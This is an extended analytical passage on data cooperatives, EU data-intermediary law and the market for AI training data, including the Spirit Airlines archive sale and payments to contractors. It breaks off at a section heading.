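When one person asks too much for their data, a buyer can usually get something similar from somebody else. Some advocates of personal data markets therefore want people to sell together. A data cooperative is an organisation owned and governed by its members, who pool their data and decide how the data is used. It is one kind of data intermediary, a body that stands between the people who supply data and those who use it. A data union also pools people's data, mainly to bargain with buyers. In a data trust, a trustee manages people's data for them and owes them a legal duty.

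### What pooling can and cannot fix

Pooling data should give sellers more bargaining power. In the earlier example, Dan's and Eve's medical records contain the same information, so a developer that has one set will pay nothing for the other. If Dan and Eve both belong to a cooperative, the developer has to pay the cooperative or do without the 10 percentage points of accuracy that either set would add.

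Pooling should also stop people from undercutting one another. The sisters Ana and Beth accept $2.22 each if they sell separately but want at least $6.27 each if they bargain together. Bargaining together works for them because there are only two of them. The table applies the same model to 1,000 people who each value privacy at $10 per unit, and shows the lowest price each cooperative member would accept if everyone outside the cooperative sells.

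| Members, out of 1,000 people | Lowest price each, correlation 0.3 | Lowest price each, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.89 | $0.09 |
| 500 | $2.91 | $0.10 |
| 900 | $3.04 | $0.19 |
| 990 | $3.96 | $1.06 |
| 999 | $5.43 | $5.03 |
| 1,000 | $5.88 | $9.08 |

With a correlation of 0.9, a cooperative that has signed up half the population raises its members' price by about a cent. Even if 990 of the 1,000 people join, the other ten reveal so much about everyone else that members would accept $1.06. A cooperative could demand more than these minimum prices if the buyer badly needed its data, but not if the buyer can get much the same data from non-members. Joint refusal is therefore more promising for a small group in which nearly everyone could join, such as people with a rare disease, than for the general public.

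A refusal also has little force if someone else has a copy of the data. Ride-hailing companies hold records of their drivers' trips, and hospitals hold their patients' files. If a cooperative asks too much for its copy, the buyer may go to the company or hospital that has the original.

Members can share some costs, such as lawyers, security and accounting. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), prepared for a reform of EU data law, estimates that a data intermediary has fixed costs of about €250,000 a year. That is 25 cents each for a million members, but €50 each for 5,000, far more than advertisers ever paid for a profile. If each member's data earned a euro a year, close to what the Reaction Wheel blogger expected from advertising, a cooperative would need 250,000 members to cover its fixed costs. It would also have to pay to recruit them, and the cost per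 recruit doesn't fall much as membership grows.

It is less clear whether members can share the work of consenting. Nicole, Vance-Law and colleagues (2025) argue in *How Can Data Cooperatives Help Build a Fair Data Economy?* that individual consent is often inadequate because data about one person are usually also data about others. They would like families, communities and institutions to make more of these decisions together, and they think cooperatives are well suited to this. But a majority vote would not satisfy the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because members who lost the vote would not have consented. If a cooperative instead lets members opt in or out of each deal, it has to ask everyone again for every buyer and can't promise a buyer a particular amount of data.

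### Cooperatives that promised an income

Few data cooperatives exist, and most research on them has been conceptual. Petreski, Marjanovic and Cheong (2025), in *What makes and breaks Data Cooperatives?*, compared six and identified four factors that may explain why some last and others dissolve: their funding, the setting they work in, what they offer members, and their dependence on large companies' platforms and technology. Six cases are too few to show which factor matters most. Funding is also hard to separate from the offer to members, because a cooperative that promises an income needs paying customers, while one that promises to help medical research can run on grants.

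LunaDNA launched at the end of 2017 as a genomic research database owned by its community. People who shared their genetic information kept ownership of it and received a financial incentive through a cryptocurrency, according to RARE Daily's *LunaDNA Shutting Down* (2024). In September 2022, LunaDNA told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that its expenses exceeded its revenue and that it had had no cash or other liquid assets on 30 June. It closed on 31 January 2024, even though genetic data seem a better product than browsing histories, since advertisers cannot collect someone's genome through a web page.

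A venture in that position has no profit to share, even if its rules for sharing profit are fair. Members' relatives also had no say in LunaDNA unless they joined, even though members' data revealed part of their relatives' genetic information.

Data unions aim at income even more directly. Nicole and colleagues found very few, and many of those are decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs. A DAO's members vote through a blockchain, a shared digital record that no single company controls, and software carries out the result, including any payments. Vana, where users pool data and vote on buyers, works similarly. The software may make it cheaper to count votes and divide money, but it doesn't find buyers or make the data worth more to them. Nicole and colleagues add that participation is often unequal and that the technical complexity of DAOs keeps people out.

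User Cooperative, a start-up that began recruiting members in 2025, plans to pay people to use a web browser called Surge. It expects its first revenue to come from targeted ads and from search engines, which pay browsers for sending them users. Google pays Mozilla about $500 million a year for searches from Firefox, even though Firefox has only about 3% of the browser market. Advertisers and search engines would be paying for an audience, so User Cooperative would be sharing ordinary browser income with its users rather than selling their data.

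Each member's dividend would be

yearly profit × (the member's clicks ÷ all members' clicks).

Suppose the cooperative makes a profit of $1 million and has a million members who each click 10,000 times a year. Each member receives $1. A member whose computer reloads a page every three seconds, day and night, would record about 10 million clicks and receive nearly $1,000, at everyone else's expense. The cooperative would need to detect such programs and pay for the detection out of the same profit.

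To protect itself from a takeover, User Cooperative has also postponed member voting until it has 1.5 million members and $15 million in cumulative revenue, which is $10 per member before costs.

### Better pay through better information

Driver's Seat, a cooperative founded in 2019, offered a free app that recorded the time, mileage and pay of drivers for companies such as Uber and Lyft. It pooled these records so it could tell drivers which companies paid best and when to work. Users could also become members, who were entitled to a share of any profit and could serve on the elected board.

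Orchi reports in *Driver's Seat Puts Data — and Power — in Gig Workers' Hands* that the app had more than 5,000 users by December 2022, up from 2,000 in September 2021. Users reported that their income rose by an average of 13%. For a driver who earns $30,000 a year, that would be $3,900, about 5,000 times what a browsing history added to the price of a year's ads. The 13% is the drivers' own estimate, and drivers who track their earnings may be the most determined to raise them. But even a tenth of that gain would be far more than any advertiser would have paid for their data.

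Because the app was free, Driver's Seat earned nothing from the drivers' higher income. It planned to sell the pooled data to local and state governments for planning and policy, according to the DRK Foundation's *Driver's Seat*. Cities wanted the data because they struggled to find out what was happening on their own streets, as the Mozilla Foundation's *gig workers find solidarity through data* explains.

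A city can also get the data without buying it. New York and Chicago now require ride-hailing companies to disclose trip data (Calacci, Rao and colleagues, 2025, *FairFare*). Such a rule covers all of a company's drivers, whereas Driver's Seat could offer a city data only from drivers who had installed its app.

Driver's Seat had support from the Rockefeller Foundation, the Ford Foundation, Mozilla, the Omidyar Network, Draper Richards Kaplan and Impact America Fund. By March 2024, however, the Platform Co-op Directory listed it as being in a phase of "reflection and introspection" and having trouble finding funding. In an initial report from January 2025, Nicole and colleagues described it as financially unsustainable as a cooperative.

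The cooperative that was going to share its profits with drivers no longer exists, but its app, which helped them earn more, is now part of a research group at Princeton University. The app is still free, and users can contribute their records to research on gig work, according to the Workers Algorithm Observatory's *WAO Driver's Seat*. Former users of the cooperative's app have to open a new account.

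### Pooling data to change a law

Some of the same researchers built FairFare, which collects drivers' records for a labour union. It measures the take rate, the share of a passenger's fare that the ride-hailing company keeps.

The Colorado-based union had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some of its organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because they could cite internal data, while the union had only anecdotes and screenshots. Over 18 months, 45 drivers contributed records of more than 76,000 trips. Colorado passed a transparency law in 2024, and organisers told Calacci and colleagues that FairFare had helped shape its wording and get it passed, though nobody can know whether it would have passed without the data.

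Forty-five drivers would have no power over a buyer, but the records they donated were enough to give a campaign some numbers. The law they hoped for would benefit every driver in the state, including those who contributed nothing. Individual drivers could therefore leave the work to others, which is a good reason for a union or a charity to pay for it. The project has since grown to more than 800 drivers and 800,000 rides, according to the CITP Blog's *Revolutionizing Rideshare*.

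### Health data for research

The Swiss cooperative MIDATA stores account holders' health records in encrypted form and lets them choose whether to contribute data to each research project. Members vote on policy at a general assembly and elect an ethics board that reviews researchers' requests for data, according to MIDATA's *My Data*. Account holders don't have to join the cooperative. MIDATA's stated purpose is public benefit, and it was still active in June 2026, according to Online Info .ch's *MIDATA Genossenschaft*.

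MIDATA account holders can also take part in research projects through apps and use services based on the same data. A patient may open an account because of a particular study, which could save MIDATA some of the cost of finding people who are interested in data governance for its own sake.

Salus.coop, in Catalonia, set out to let people donate health data on terms they chose. It began in 2016 with a feasibility study on breast cancer and had 46 members in 2017, according to slides by Salus Coop. Its backers included the Mobile World Capital foundation. By 2020 it had written a licence for data donation after asking citizens to judge more than 8,000 scenarios in which they might donate (Saluscoop, 2020).

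The licence did not attract paying customers. According to the January 2025 report by Nicole and colleagues, pharmaceutical companies had already acquired the health data they could make money from. Salus.coop could add data on members' income and the air they breathed, which can give early warning of illness, but neither drug companies nor healthcare providers would pay for it. The data may still be useful to society, because a city that learned which streets were making people ill could do something about it, even though nobody would profit.

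The table sets these ventures side by side.

| Venture | Main benefit offered | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| LunaDNA | Financial reward for sharing genetic data | Closed in January 2024 |
| User Cooperative | Dividends based on clicks | Recruiting members and raising start-up money in 2025 |
| Driver's Seat | Advice on earnings, plus a share of any profit | Cooperative ended; free app now part of a Princeton research group |
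| FairFare | Evidence for a union's campaign | Grew from 45 drivers to more than 800 |
| MIDATA | Control of health data and access to research projects | Active in June 2026 |
| Salus.coop | Donation of health data on chosen terms | Listed as a data cooperative in July 2025 |

The ventures that offered information or supported research have a better record, partly because their task was easier. A cooperative that promises no payments only has to cover its running costs, and it can ask a foundation or university for help. These ventures' survival is therefore weak evidence that buyers value the data, but better evidence that people will pool data for free when they care about the purpose. Many of CitizenMe's users were also willing to do this.

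### Europe's certified intermediaries

The European Union has tried to encourage data intermediaries through its Data Governance Act, passed in 2022. The Act is based on the idea that people and companies would share more data if they could trust the intermediaries.

Under the act, a company that offers data intermediation must notify a national authority and provide the service through a separate legal entity. Once approved, it may use an official label. It must also be neutral, which essentially means that it connects suppliers and users of data but does not exploit the data itself. This rule is meant to avoid conflicts of interest, since an intermediary that also sold advertising would profit whenever people shared more data, and they could not rely on its advice about whether to share.

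The act has a separate scheme for data altruism, the voluntary sharing of data for public-interest purposes such as medical research. Organisations can register and use a trust label if they are non-profit and transparent and have safeguards for the people who provide data. The Commission was supposed to write a detailed rulebook for them.

When the Commission proposed the law, it expected 100 to 150 intermediaries in the European market. By November 2025, only 27 had registered. Governments were partly to blame for the shortfall. In May 2024 the Commission began legal proceedings against 18 member states for not telling it which authority would be in charge, and six still had not done so 18 months later. Some intermediaries may also be operating without registering. The French authority complained about an exemption for "closed groups", which companies appear to have used to avoid the rules.

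The register includes intermediaries that only help companies share data with one another, so at most 27 registered services deal with individuals. The Commission's staff report that the market is immature and that few people know such services exist.

The Commission's staff also found that those consulted "almost consistently" had difficulty finding a sound financial model when they could not offer added-value services. Intermediaries complained in particular about limits on enriching data and on analysing data from different sectors together. Under these rules, an intermediary can charge for introducing a hospital to a patient, but would find it much harder to sell the hospital an analysis of 10,000 patients. The analysis is probably worth more, for the same reason that drivers gained more from Driver's Seat's advice than they could have by selling their records.

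The neutrality rule protects people's trust but also rules out some of the best ways to pay for the service. Data altruism had similar problems. Respondents to a public consultation named administrative or legal complexity as its biggest obstacle, followed by low trust and financial sustainability.

### The plan to make registration voluntary

In November 2025 the Commission proposed making the scheme for intermediaries voluntary. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, the same unfinished package that would let developers train AI on personal data without consent. Intermediaries could choose whether to register and use the label, and would no longer need a separate legal entity. The proposal would also drop the rulebook for data altruism, which no one has yet had to follow, and member states' duty to make national arrangements for altruism. The Commission's staff accept that these changes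 could weaken oversight and trust but expect little harm while the market is so small.

Their forecast of the benefits is optimistic because it starts from 150 intermediaries, the top of the old forecast, when only 27 have registered. They estimate that a separate entity costs €40,000 a year plus about €2,000 to set up, which is 17% of an intermediary's fixed costs of €250,000. They then assume that each 10% fall in costs would bring in 8% to 14% more intermediaries, and conclude that the change would add 21 to 36. Starting from 27, the same method adds only about four to six.

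The 17% is doubtful as well. The €40,000 saving is for a company with 50 employees, which the Commission's staff consider typical, while the €250,000 includes only two and a half full-time staff. At the average labour cost used elsewhere in the same document, 50 employees would cost about €3.1 million a year, so the reform would save little more than 1% of the wage bill. Some companies would save much more. One medium-sized firm told the Commission that splitting off its intermediation business would cost it more than €1 million. But for a typical intermediary, the separate entity seems too small a burden to explain why it has too few customers.

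### Whether capital and better laws would have helped

Supporters of data cooperatives reply that they have not yet had a fair chance. In their July 2025 report for the Project Liberty Institute and the Decentralization Research Center, two organisations that promote alternatives to the big platforms, Nicole and colleagues compare data cooperatives with the rural electric cooperatives that Americans formed in the 1930s. More than 900 of these now supply 42 million people. The electric cooperatives had federal loans and guidance, and farmers' cooperatives had favourable tax treatment and antitrust exemptions, but data cooperatives have had little comparable help.

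Data cooperatives also struggle to raise money from investors. A venture capital fund expects to sell its stake at a profit within several years, but a cooperative exists to keep ownership with its members. Nicole and colleagues suggest hybrids, such as a cooperative that owns part of an ordinary company. According to the Project Liberty Institute's *From Theory to Action*, others in the movement want common technical standards and stronger consumer rights over data, so that people could move their data from a platform to a cooperative.

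These cases do not show that the shortage of capital, though real, was the main problem. Driver's Seat had six well-known backers and still could not support itself. LunaDNA spent more than it earned, so extra money would have kept it open longer but would not have made it profitable unless it had also found more customers. Growth can also cause problems. *The Blown Head Gasket Effect* (Tortorici, 2026) describes how The Drivers Cooperative, a driver-owned ride-hailing company in New York, tried to grow and ended up with a split between its members and the platform they were supposed to own.

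Rural electric cooperatives also sold electricity that their members needed and paid for every month, so they could repay federal loans for poles and wires out of those bills. Members of a data cooperative expect to receive money, and the cooperative has to find an outside buyer before it can pay them or repay a loan. Investor-owned marketplaces can look for the same buyers. Mehta, Dawande and Mookerjee argue in *Can data cooperatives sustain themselves?* that such marketplaces can compete effectively with cooperatives and that cooperatives are "not indispensable".

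The argument about access to data is stronger, at least for gig workers. European law already gives people a right to a copy of the data a company holds about them. The Worker Info Exchange in London tried to use this right to build a pool of drivers' records, but Calacci and colleagues report that the platforms did not comply and that drivers had little legal recourse. The right is of little use to a cooperative if companies can ignore it. Better enforcement would help drivers see how the companies set their pay and give unions better evidence, but it would not help Salus.coop, because drug companies do not want the information it offers.

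The Data Governance Act can be used to argue either for or against legal recognition of data intermediaries. It gave them an official status and a label, but few came forward. Supporters of recognition can fairly answer that the Act also restricted how intermediaries earned money and that several governments were late in applying it. A voluntary scheme would be a better test, because the rules would not explain why an intermediary still could not support itself.

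Some of the experts whom Nicole and colleagues consulted doubt that better laws would be enough. Primavera de Filippi, a research director at the French national research centre CNRS, told them, "The business model of individual data is not a good business model." She thought collective data had better prospects, but only with collective bargaining and a way for buyers to check the data's accuracy. These checks would add to a cooperative's costs.

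The July report's most practical suggestion is to begin with cooperatives that already exist for another purpose. The Kerala Food Platform, which an Indian state government announced in 2020, ran its pilot through a local cooperative bank where more than 1,000 farmers were already registered, so it did not have to recruit strangers. Farmers enter data about their crops and in return can sell the crops at above the market price and see pooled data that help them plan.

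Credit unions, which are banks owned by their customers, have gone further towards selling data. Since 2023 some American credit unions have pooled their customers' records, with identifying details removed, in the Credit Union Data Exchange. Approved companies, including retailers and financial technology firms, can pay for access. The exchange uses the revenue to cover its costs and passes the rest to the credit unions. American credit unions have about 142 million members, more than any data cooperative could realistically recruit. But the credit unions control the data and receive the money, so a buyer deals with them as it would with any other data holder.

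## What AI developers pay for, and who receives the money

When a developer licenses data from a publisher or a social network, it signs one contract, however many people wrote the material. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) lists 73 public deals for AI data from 2016 to 2025, drawn from press releases, company announcements and news reports. News accounted for 26 of them, and most of the rest covered images, academic publications or material that people had posted online. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 of the 73 deals.

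Only 16 of the 73 entries have a published price. These total $677.3 million, of which $250 million is News Corp's five-year licence to OpenAI. The total is conservative because Jia and colleagues used the bottom of any reported range and counted only one year of deals that pay annually. The 73 entries also include four legal disputes, among them The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI, and six entries whose status Jia and colleagues mark as unclear.

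Six of the deals mention sharing revenue with the people who made the data. In two of them, the AI companies Perplexity and ProRata share revenue with news publishers, who may or may not pass it on to journalists. The other four appear to pay individuals: Adobe's with stock photographers, ElevenLabs' with voice actors, Mubert's with musicians and an unnamed developer's with HarperCollins authors.

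Jia and colleagues conclude that documented payments to creators round to zero. That is true of the published figures, but they found only one, the $2,500 that a HarperCollins author receives for one book. If a thousand authors accepted, they would receive $2.5 million in total. Their list of deals is better evidence that creators are seldom included than of how much creators earn when they are.

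### Posts, books and newspaper articles

Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for access to posts that volunteers wrote. By early 2024 Reddit had $203 million in data licences, according to Jia and colleagues, and its users received none of it. Reddit has since reported $36 million of licensing revenue in one quarter, according to PPC Land (2026), a digital advertising trade publication. At that rate, Reddit would receive $144 million a year, which would be $1.44 per person if 100 million users shared it equally.

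Reddit could make these deals without asking its users again or paying them, because they had already accepted terms that let it reuse their posts. It also controls access to new posts and can sue companies that copy them without a licence. Users can delete their old posts, but this does not remove the copies developers already have.

Jia and colleagues warn that people will produce less data of good quality if they get no share of the proceeds. That seems unlikely for Reddit, where people posted for years without expecting money and probably wouldn't post more for $1.44. The warning is more convincing for newspapers, because they have to pay reporters and they lose income if readers get the same news from a chatbot.

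HarperCollins asked its authors for permission to license their books for AI training. An AI developer would pay $5,000 per title, split equally between the publisher and the author. For an 80,000-word book, the author's half comes to about three cents a word. The offer was easy to arrange because HarperCollins already had its authors' addresses and bank details. HarperCollins also had a reason to ask that Reddit did not, because older publishing contracts often leave it unclear whether the publisher may license a book for this use.

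The $5,000 is a poor measure of what a book adds to a model. Under this deal, a developer would pay $5 million for a thousand titles. It could instead buy printed copies at $20 each, for perhaps $20,000, and pay to scan them. Under the reasoning of the 2025 Anthropic ruling, it could lawfully train on the scans. Much of the $5,000 therefore probably pays for clean files and protection against a lawsuit.

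Most journalists get nothing from their employers' licences. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the French newspaper Le Monde a notable exception because it gives its journalists 25% of the revenue, and they attribute this to the bargaining power of the journalists' union. News Corp receives part of its payment as credits for OpenAI's services, which would be hard to share with journalists.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also found that music sold for €0.30 to €2 a track and video for $1 to $4 a minute. A musician could expect at most €24 for a 12-track album, while 100 hours of video would bring $6,000 to $24,000, less any intermediary's share. Few people have that much usable footage, and those who do are more like small suppliers than ordinary internet users.

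### Why developers want office records

The trade in records of ordinary office work is growing faster. Protege, a company that helps businesses decide whether their internal data are fit to sell, had handled at least $100 million of data deals in 2026 by August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, according to the Chinese news report *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (朱, 2026). Protege's total for those eight months or less is about 15% of the value of everything Jia and colleagues could find a price for over a decade.

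Developers want these records to train agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. 朱 gives the example of an employee who cannot log in to a website. A support ticket records the complaint, a Slack conversation shows engineers working out the cause, an email contains the solution, and the code archive shows what they changed. Together these files show how people solved a problem, and developers can rarely find such records on the public web.

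Some companies use such archives to build "reinforcement learning gyms", simulated workplaces where an agent practises tasks and receives a score. Futurism's *Whale Fall* cites a report that Anthropic was considering spending $1 billion on them in 2026. Much of that money would presumably pay for engineering, so the figure does not measure what the underlying data are worth.

People are harder to replace in an office archive than in a collection of similar records. The login example loses most of its value without the engineers' conversation. If everyone involved could veto a sale, each could hold out for a large share of the price, and one refusal could spoil the example for the buyer. An employer that controls the whole archive avoids this problem by selling it without asking anyone.

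### The Spirit Airlines sale

Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal data on 14 August 2026 with a bid of $10 million, about three months after the airline stopped flying. Mercor, which hires experts to produce AI training data, made the next-highest bid, $7.5 million. *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline's Data* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the deal as a sign of AI companies' ambition to automate white-collar work.

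The 100 million emails came from 80,000 accounts. Besides these and the 500 million Teams messages, the court documents that PPC Land examined list about 30 million lines of code, 175,658 employee records going back to 1986, payroll files, IT support tickets, maintenance records and board presentations. The sale left out 97.5 million customer profiles and nearly 31 million recordings of customers' calls. Spirit kept the right to sell its customer list, with each traveller's yearly spending, to other travel and hospitality companies.

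Google's $10 million works out at 1.7 cents per message, about $57 per employee record or $125 per email account. Each figure overstates the item's price because the $10 million also bought everything else on the list. The price per message may be as low as 0.4 cents, since a November court filing counted 1.9 billion emails and 664 million Teams items, according to *Your Commits Are for Sale* (SmarterArticles, 2026). But *Judge signs off on sale of Spirit Airlines' data to Google* (Smalley, 2026) still gave the earlier figures after the filing.

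The auction gives only a lower limit for *v*, the value of the data to the buyer. Google evidently thought the archive was worth at least $10 million, but it only had to outbid Mercor, so the archive may have been worth several times that to Google.

Spirit filed notice of the result at 10 p.m. on a Friday, and objections were due by 4 p.m. on Monday. The flight attendants' union, the Association of Flight Attendants-CWA, objected that the agreement protected customers much better than employees, although most of the sensitive material was about employees. Its president, Sara Nelson, said that Spirit still owed its flight attendants holiday and sick pay. "We did not and do not consent," she said in a statement published by CWA, the union's parent organisation.

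Spirit's investment banker told the court that the data contained no personally identifiable information, according to Axios' *Google wins bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents* (2026). The agreement still required a contractor to remove such information before delivery while preserving "referential integrity", the links between records. *Spirit Airlines data* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google would choose and pay the contractor.

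Suppose an employer replaces a pilot's name with "Employee 4471" in every file. A model can still connect her emails, shifts and training records, which makes the data useful. But a former colleague who remembers that she was the only pilot who missed a certain flight could work out who Employee 4471 is and then read everything else about her. The privacy lawyer Alan Chapell, quoted by PPC Land, pointed out that Google argues in competition cases that search data are almost impossible to anonymise.

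In October, 121 members of Congress asked Google and Spirit to halt the deal. In their letter, they warned that removing names and email addresses does not necessarily make data anonymous (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data*). The union made narrower demands, saying in its court filing that it did not want to prevent Spirit from making money from the data and that its members' interest was in confidentiality (Hong, 2026, *‘Adding insult to injury’*).

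The union withdrew its objection on 9 November after winning much of what it wanted. Google agreed to leave out health records, drug and alcohol tests, disciplinary records and identity documents. It also agreed to a check by an independent assessor chosen in consultation with the unions, and to keep the data in a secure environment (Shepardson, 2026, *Google agrees to additional privacy protections in Spirit Airlines data sale*). The judge approved the sale on 17 November.

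The people who wrote the messages receive no money under the reported terms. Novaknown's *Spirit Email Messages Auctioned to Google for AI Training* (2026) reports that lenders are paid first and that executives' bonuses depend partly on the sale. The flight attendants did better than unorganised workers would have, because they already had a union with lawyers who could meet a deadline of less than three days. The union got them better conditions, but no money and no right to refuse.

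### Brokers for failed start-ups

Smaller companies sell their files through firms that help them close down. SimpleClosure, an American firm that handles the taxes and paperwork of dissolving a company, added data sales in April 2026. By October it had handled more than 150 deals and expected to return over $10 million to start-ups by the end of the year, according to *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs*. The founder of one cryptocurrency start-up received about $25,000 for its code and expected about $15,000 more for its Slack messages, documents and designs.

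Buyers typically pay $10,000 to $100,000 for a company's archive, according to heise online's *Lucrative internal data*. The same article says that a broker had taken in a little over $1 million from almost 100 sales. That averages slightly more than $10,000 per sale, so most sales were probably near the bottom of the range. The captioning company cielo24 received more, selling 13 years of messages, emails and work tickets for "hundreds of thousands of dollars", according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*.

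If 20 people worked at a start-up that sells its files for $40,000, an equal split would give each of them $2,000. That is far more than any of the consumer data apps could keep paying each user, and sending 20 payments would cost little. So the value per person in this market is sometimes high enough to share. Workers get nothing because they have no claim to the files, and the money usually goes to investors and senior creditors.

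Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor, told MIT Technology Review that employers should need express consent to sell workers' data, but that no federal law bans such sales. Greg Ewing, an attorney, called the data "legally radioactive". Companies hold customer records as well as employees' messages, and SpaceX has discussed buying such records from defunct start-ups to train its model Grok. Constantin (2026) notes in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* that in Europe a defunct company cannot sell data it never had the right to sell.

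A company that doesn't need the money can refuse to sell its data. In June 2026 the software company Warmly announced that HubSpot was buying it, and eight days later Mercor offered up to $300,000 for Warmly's internal messages, code and meeting transcripts. Warmly's chief executive, Max Greenwald, turned down this and several similar offers, according to 朱. If he had accepted, his employees would have had little power to stop the sale of their messages.

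The same month, Google offered to pay some makers of popular Android apps for their source code, including code from abandoned projects. The developers would keep their rights and could sell the code elsewhere. SmarterArticles reports that Google's email did not mention artificial intelligence, although a page it linked to did. Some of these developers may well work alone, so this comes close to a personal data market. Their advantages over Reddit's users are that they own the code and that Google apparently cannot get it from anyone else. But Google approached developers whose apps had millions of downloads, and it did not need to make the same offer to everyone who has written a program.

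### Paying people to produce data

Developers pay individuals much more readily for commissioned data. For example, a lawyer might mark a contract drafted by an AI system and explain the mistakes. Mercor recruits people for this kind of work and charges developers the workers' hourly pay plus a fee for coordination and quality control. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas put Mercor's revenue at $450 million a year, which means it takes in about as much every eight days as Google paid for the Spirit archive.

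In October 2025 Mercor said it paid contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. Those figures are a year old, and pay varies widely between general rating tasks and specialised medical work. At $85 an hour, a contractor earns in 40 minutes what Google paid for each Spirit employee record.

The condition for a sale, *v* > *a* + *c*, is much easier to meet for this kind of work. The developer orders answers its model is currently getting wrong, so it can reasonably expect a high *v*. The transaction cost *c* is also spread over many hours. If Mercor spends $200 to recruit and check a lawyer who then works for 100 hours, that adds $2 per hour. Spending the same amount to recruit someone selling their browsing history would cost more than advertisers would pay for that history over two centuries.

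The asking price *a* is also more stable for professional work than for personal data. A lawyer knows roughly what an hour of legal work is worth because law firms pay for it. Most people have no similar guide for pricing their private messages, which is why suggested prices and defaults could change their answers so much in the experiments.

A contractor can also withhold the data, since the answer to a new question does not exist until she writes it. Reddit's users, by contrast, wrote their posts years before Google paid for them. A developer can replace an individual contractor if many others can do the same task, but it still has to pay one of them.

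Commissioning also avoids what Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call the verification paradox. Buyers cannot judge an archive without looking at it, but once they have looked, they may have a copy and no longer need to pay. A developer that commissions work can set a short paid test and compare several people's answers before ordering more, and it can stop hiring those who do badly.

Checking quality can involve watching people work. In October 2026, workers on Outlier, Scale AI's platform for commissioned data, complained of surveillance, and Scale denied the accusations. A developer has legitimate reasons to check that an expert wrote an answer herself rather than copying it from a chatbot. But records of how she works could also become training data, and a contractor who depends on the income may find it hard to refuse monitoring.

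A contractor is normally paid once and gets no continuing share of what the AI company earns, even if her answers improve a model that millions of people use. Her answers may also help automate her profession, and refusing the work would barely slow this if other experts accept it. Commissioned data therefore has a working labour market, with some of the usual problems of labour markets, but this market does not pay people for their old posts and messages.

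### Who can refuse

| What the developer buys | Price | Who gets the money | Whose refusal can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | About $60 million a year from Google | Reddit | Reddit's |
| News Corp articles | About $250 million over five years, partly in credits | News Corp | News Corp's |
| A HarperCollins book | $5,000 | Author and publisher, half each | The author's or the publisher's |
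| Spirit's internal records | $10 million | Mainly creditors | The airline's or the court's |
| A failed start-up's files | Usually $10,000 to $100,000 | Mainly investors and creditors | The company's |
| Expert answers through Mercor | An hourly rate plus a fee | Contractor and Mercor | The contractor's, for her own work |

Individuals get paid in the two cases where they can refuse. A right to refuse might not bring payment in the other cases, because people could ask for too much. In the Facebook study by Collis and colleagues, the median person wanted $750 for a whole archive. If the holders of Spirit's 80,000 email accounts had each asked for that much, the total would have been $60 million, six times what Google paid for everything.

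Work emails may be less private than a Facebook account, and some of Spirit's staff would surely have accepted much less money. But Google wanted whole conversations, and buying only from the people who asked for the least would have left gaps in most of them. If each employee's consent had been required, Google would most likely have bought nothing or paid a smaller group to re-create the work.

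### What the undisclosed terms hide

The list by Jia and colleagues has 57 entries without a price. Four are the legal disputes, which leaves 53 possible deals. If each were worth $25 million, the median published price, they would add about $1.3 billion, roughly twice the disclosed total. But small deals are probably more common among those without a published price, because companies listed on a stock exchange signed most of the deals with known prices, and such companies have to tell shareholders about important sources of income.

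A published price can also be a poor measure of what training data is worth. OpenAI's payment to News Corp includes credits that cost OpenAI less to provide than News Corp would pay for them, and some news licences let a chatbot display current articles as well as train on old ones. Other deals settle or prevent a legal claim. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors was more than double the disclosed total for all 16 priced deals, but it is weak evidence of what those books added to its models.

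Jia and colleagues propose to make pricing more open. A developer would train a small model on a sample of the data, measure the improvement and use it to estimate the value of the full collection. Software would record which data went into each model, so that the proceeds could go to the people who supplied the data. This could help a specialised archive find a buyer and a fair price. It would not raise the value of one more ordinary Reddit user's posts, and some sellers might learn from an accurate test that their data are worth less than they hoped.

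Secrecy does the most harm to people who have something valuable to sell but little experience selling it. An Android developer who receives Google's offer cannot find out what others were paid, while Google knows what each of them accepted. MIT Technology Review found that no company had published tests comparing models trained on real workplace data with models trained on the alternatives. Without such tests or a public record of past sales, the developer has little basis for deciding whether to accept the offer, ask for more or keep the code.

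## The cost of asking and paying millions of people

When Google contacts an Android developer, she has one offer to consider, and Google already knows who she is. A company that wanted permission to train on the posts or photographs of a million people would have to approach each of them separately, and most would be strangers.

A buyer would first have to find out who holds the rights. A photograph on a forum may belong to the person who posted it, to a news agency or to somebody's employer, and the file seldom shows which. Jia and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 1,800 datasets in which over 70% left out licence details. Among those that gave a licence, the error rate was above 50%. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem legal opacity. A buyer can't tell from the data whether the people behind it consented, and may still not know after investigating.

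The company then needs a working address for each person, a notice they can understand and terms they will accept. A standard form is cheap, but people may want different terms. One photographer may allow research but refuse commercial use, while another may care only about the price. The company also has to check that each person is real and made what they are selling.

Contributors who are paid according to how their data is used need a record of that use. Jia and colleagues want every dataset and model to carry a list of its sources, including small contributors, but they point out that nobody has an efficient way to record combinations of data from millions of people. The effect of one person's data also depends on how the developer later filters it and sets up the training, and the developer may not want to reveal those choices. A flat fee avoids the tracking, but the contributor gives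 up any share in the model's later success.

The company also has to handle withdrawals. If 1% of a million contributors change their minds each year, it has to process 10,000 removals, or about 27 a day. It can delete their files promptly and leave them out of the next model, but it can't retrain a large model 27 times a day. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", which aims to remove the influence of particular data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch, but it is hard to prove that no influence remains. For now, the company can honestly promise withdrawal only from future models.

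### Why the legal default matters when bargaining is expensive

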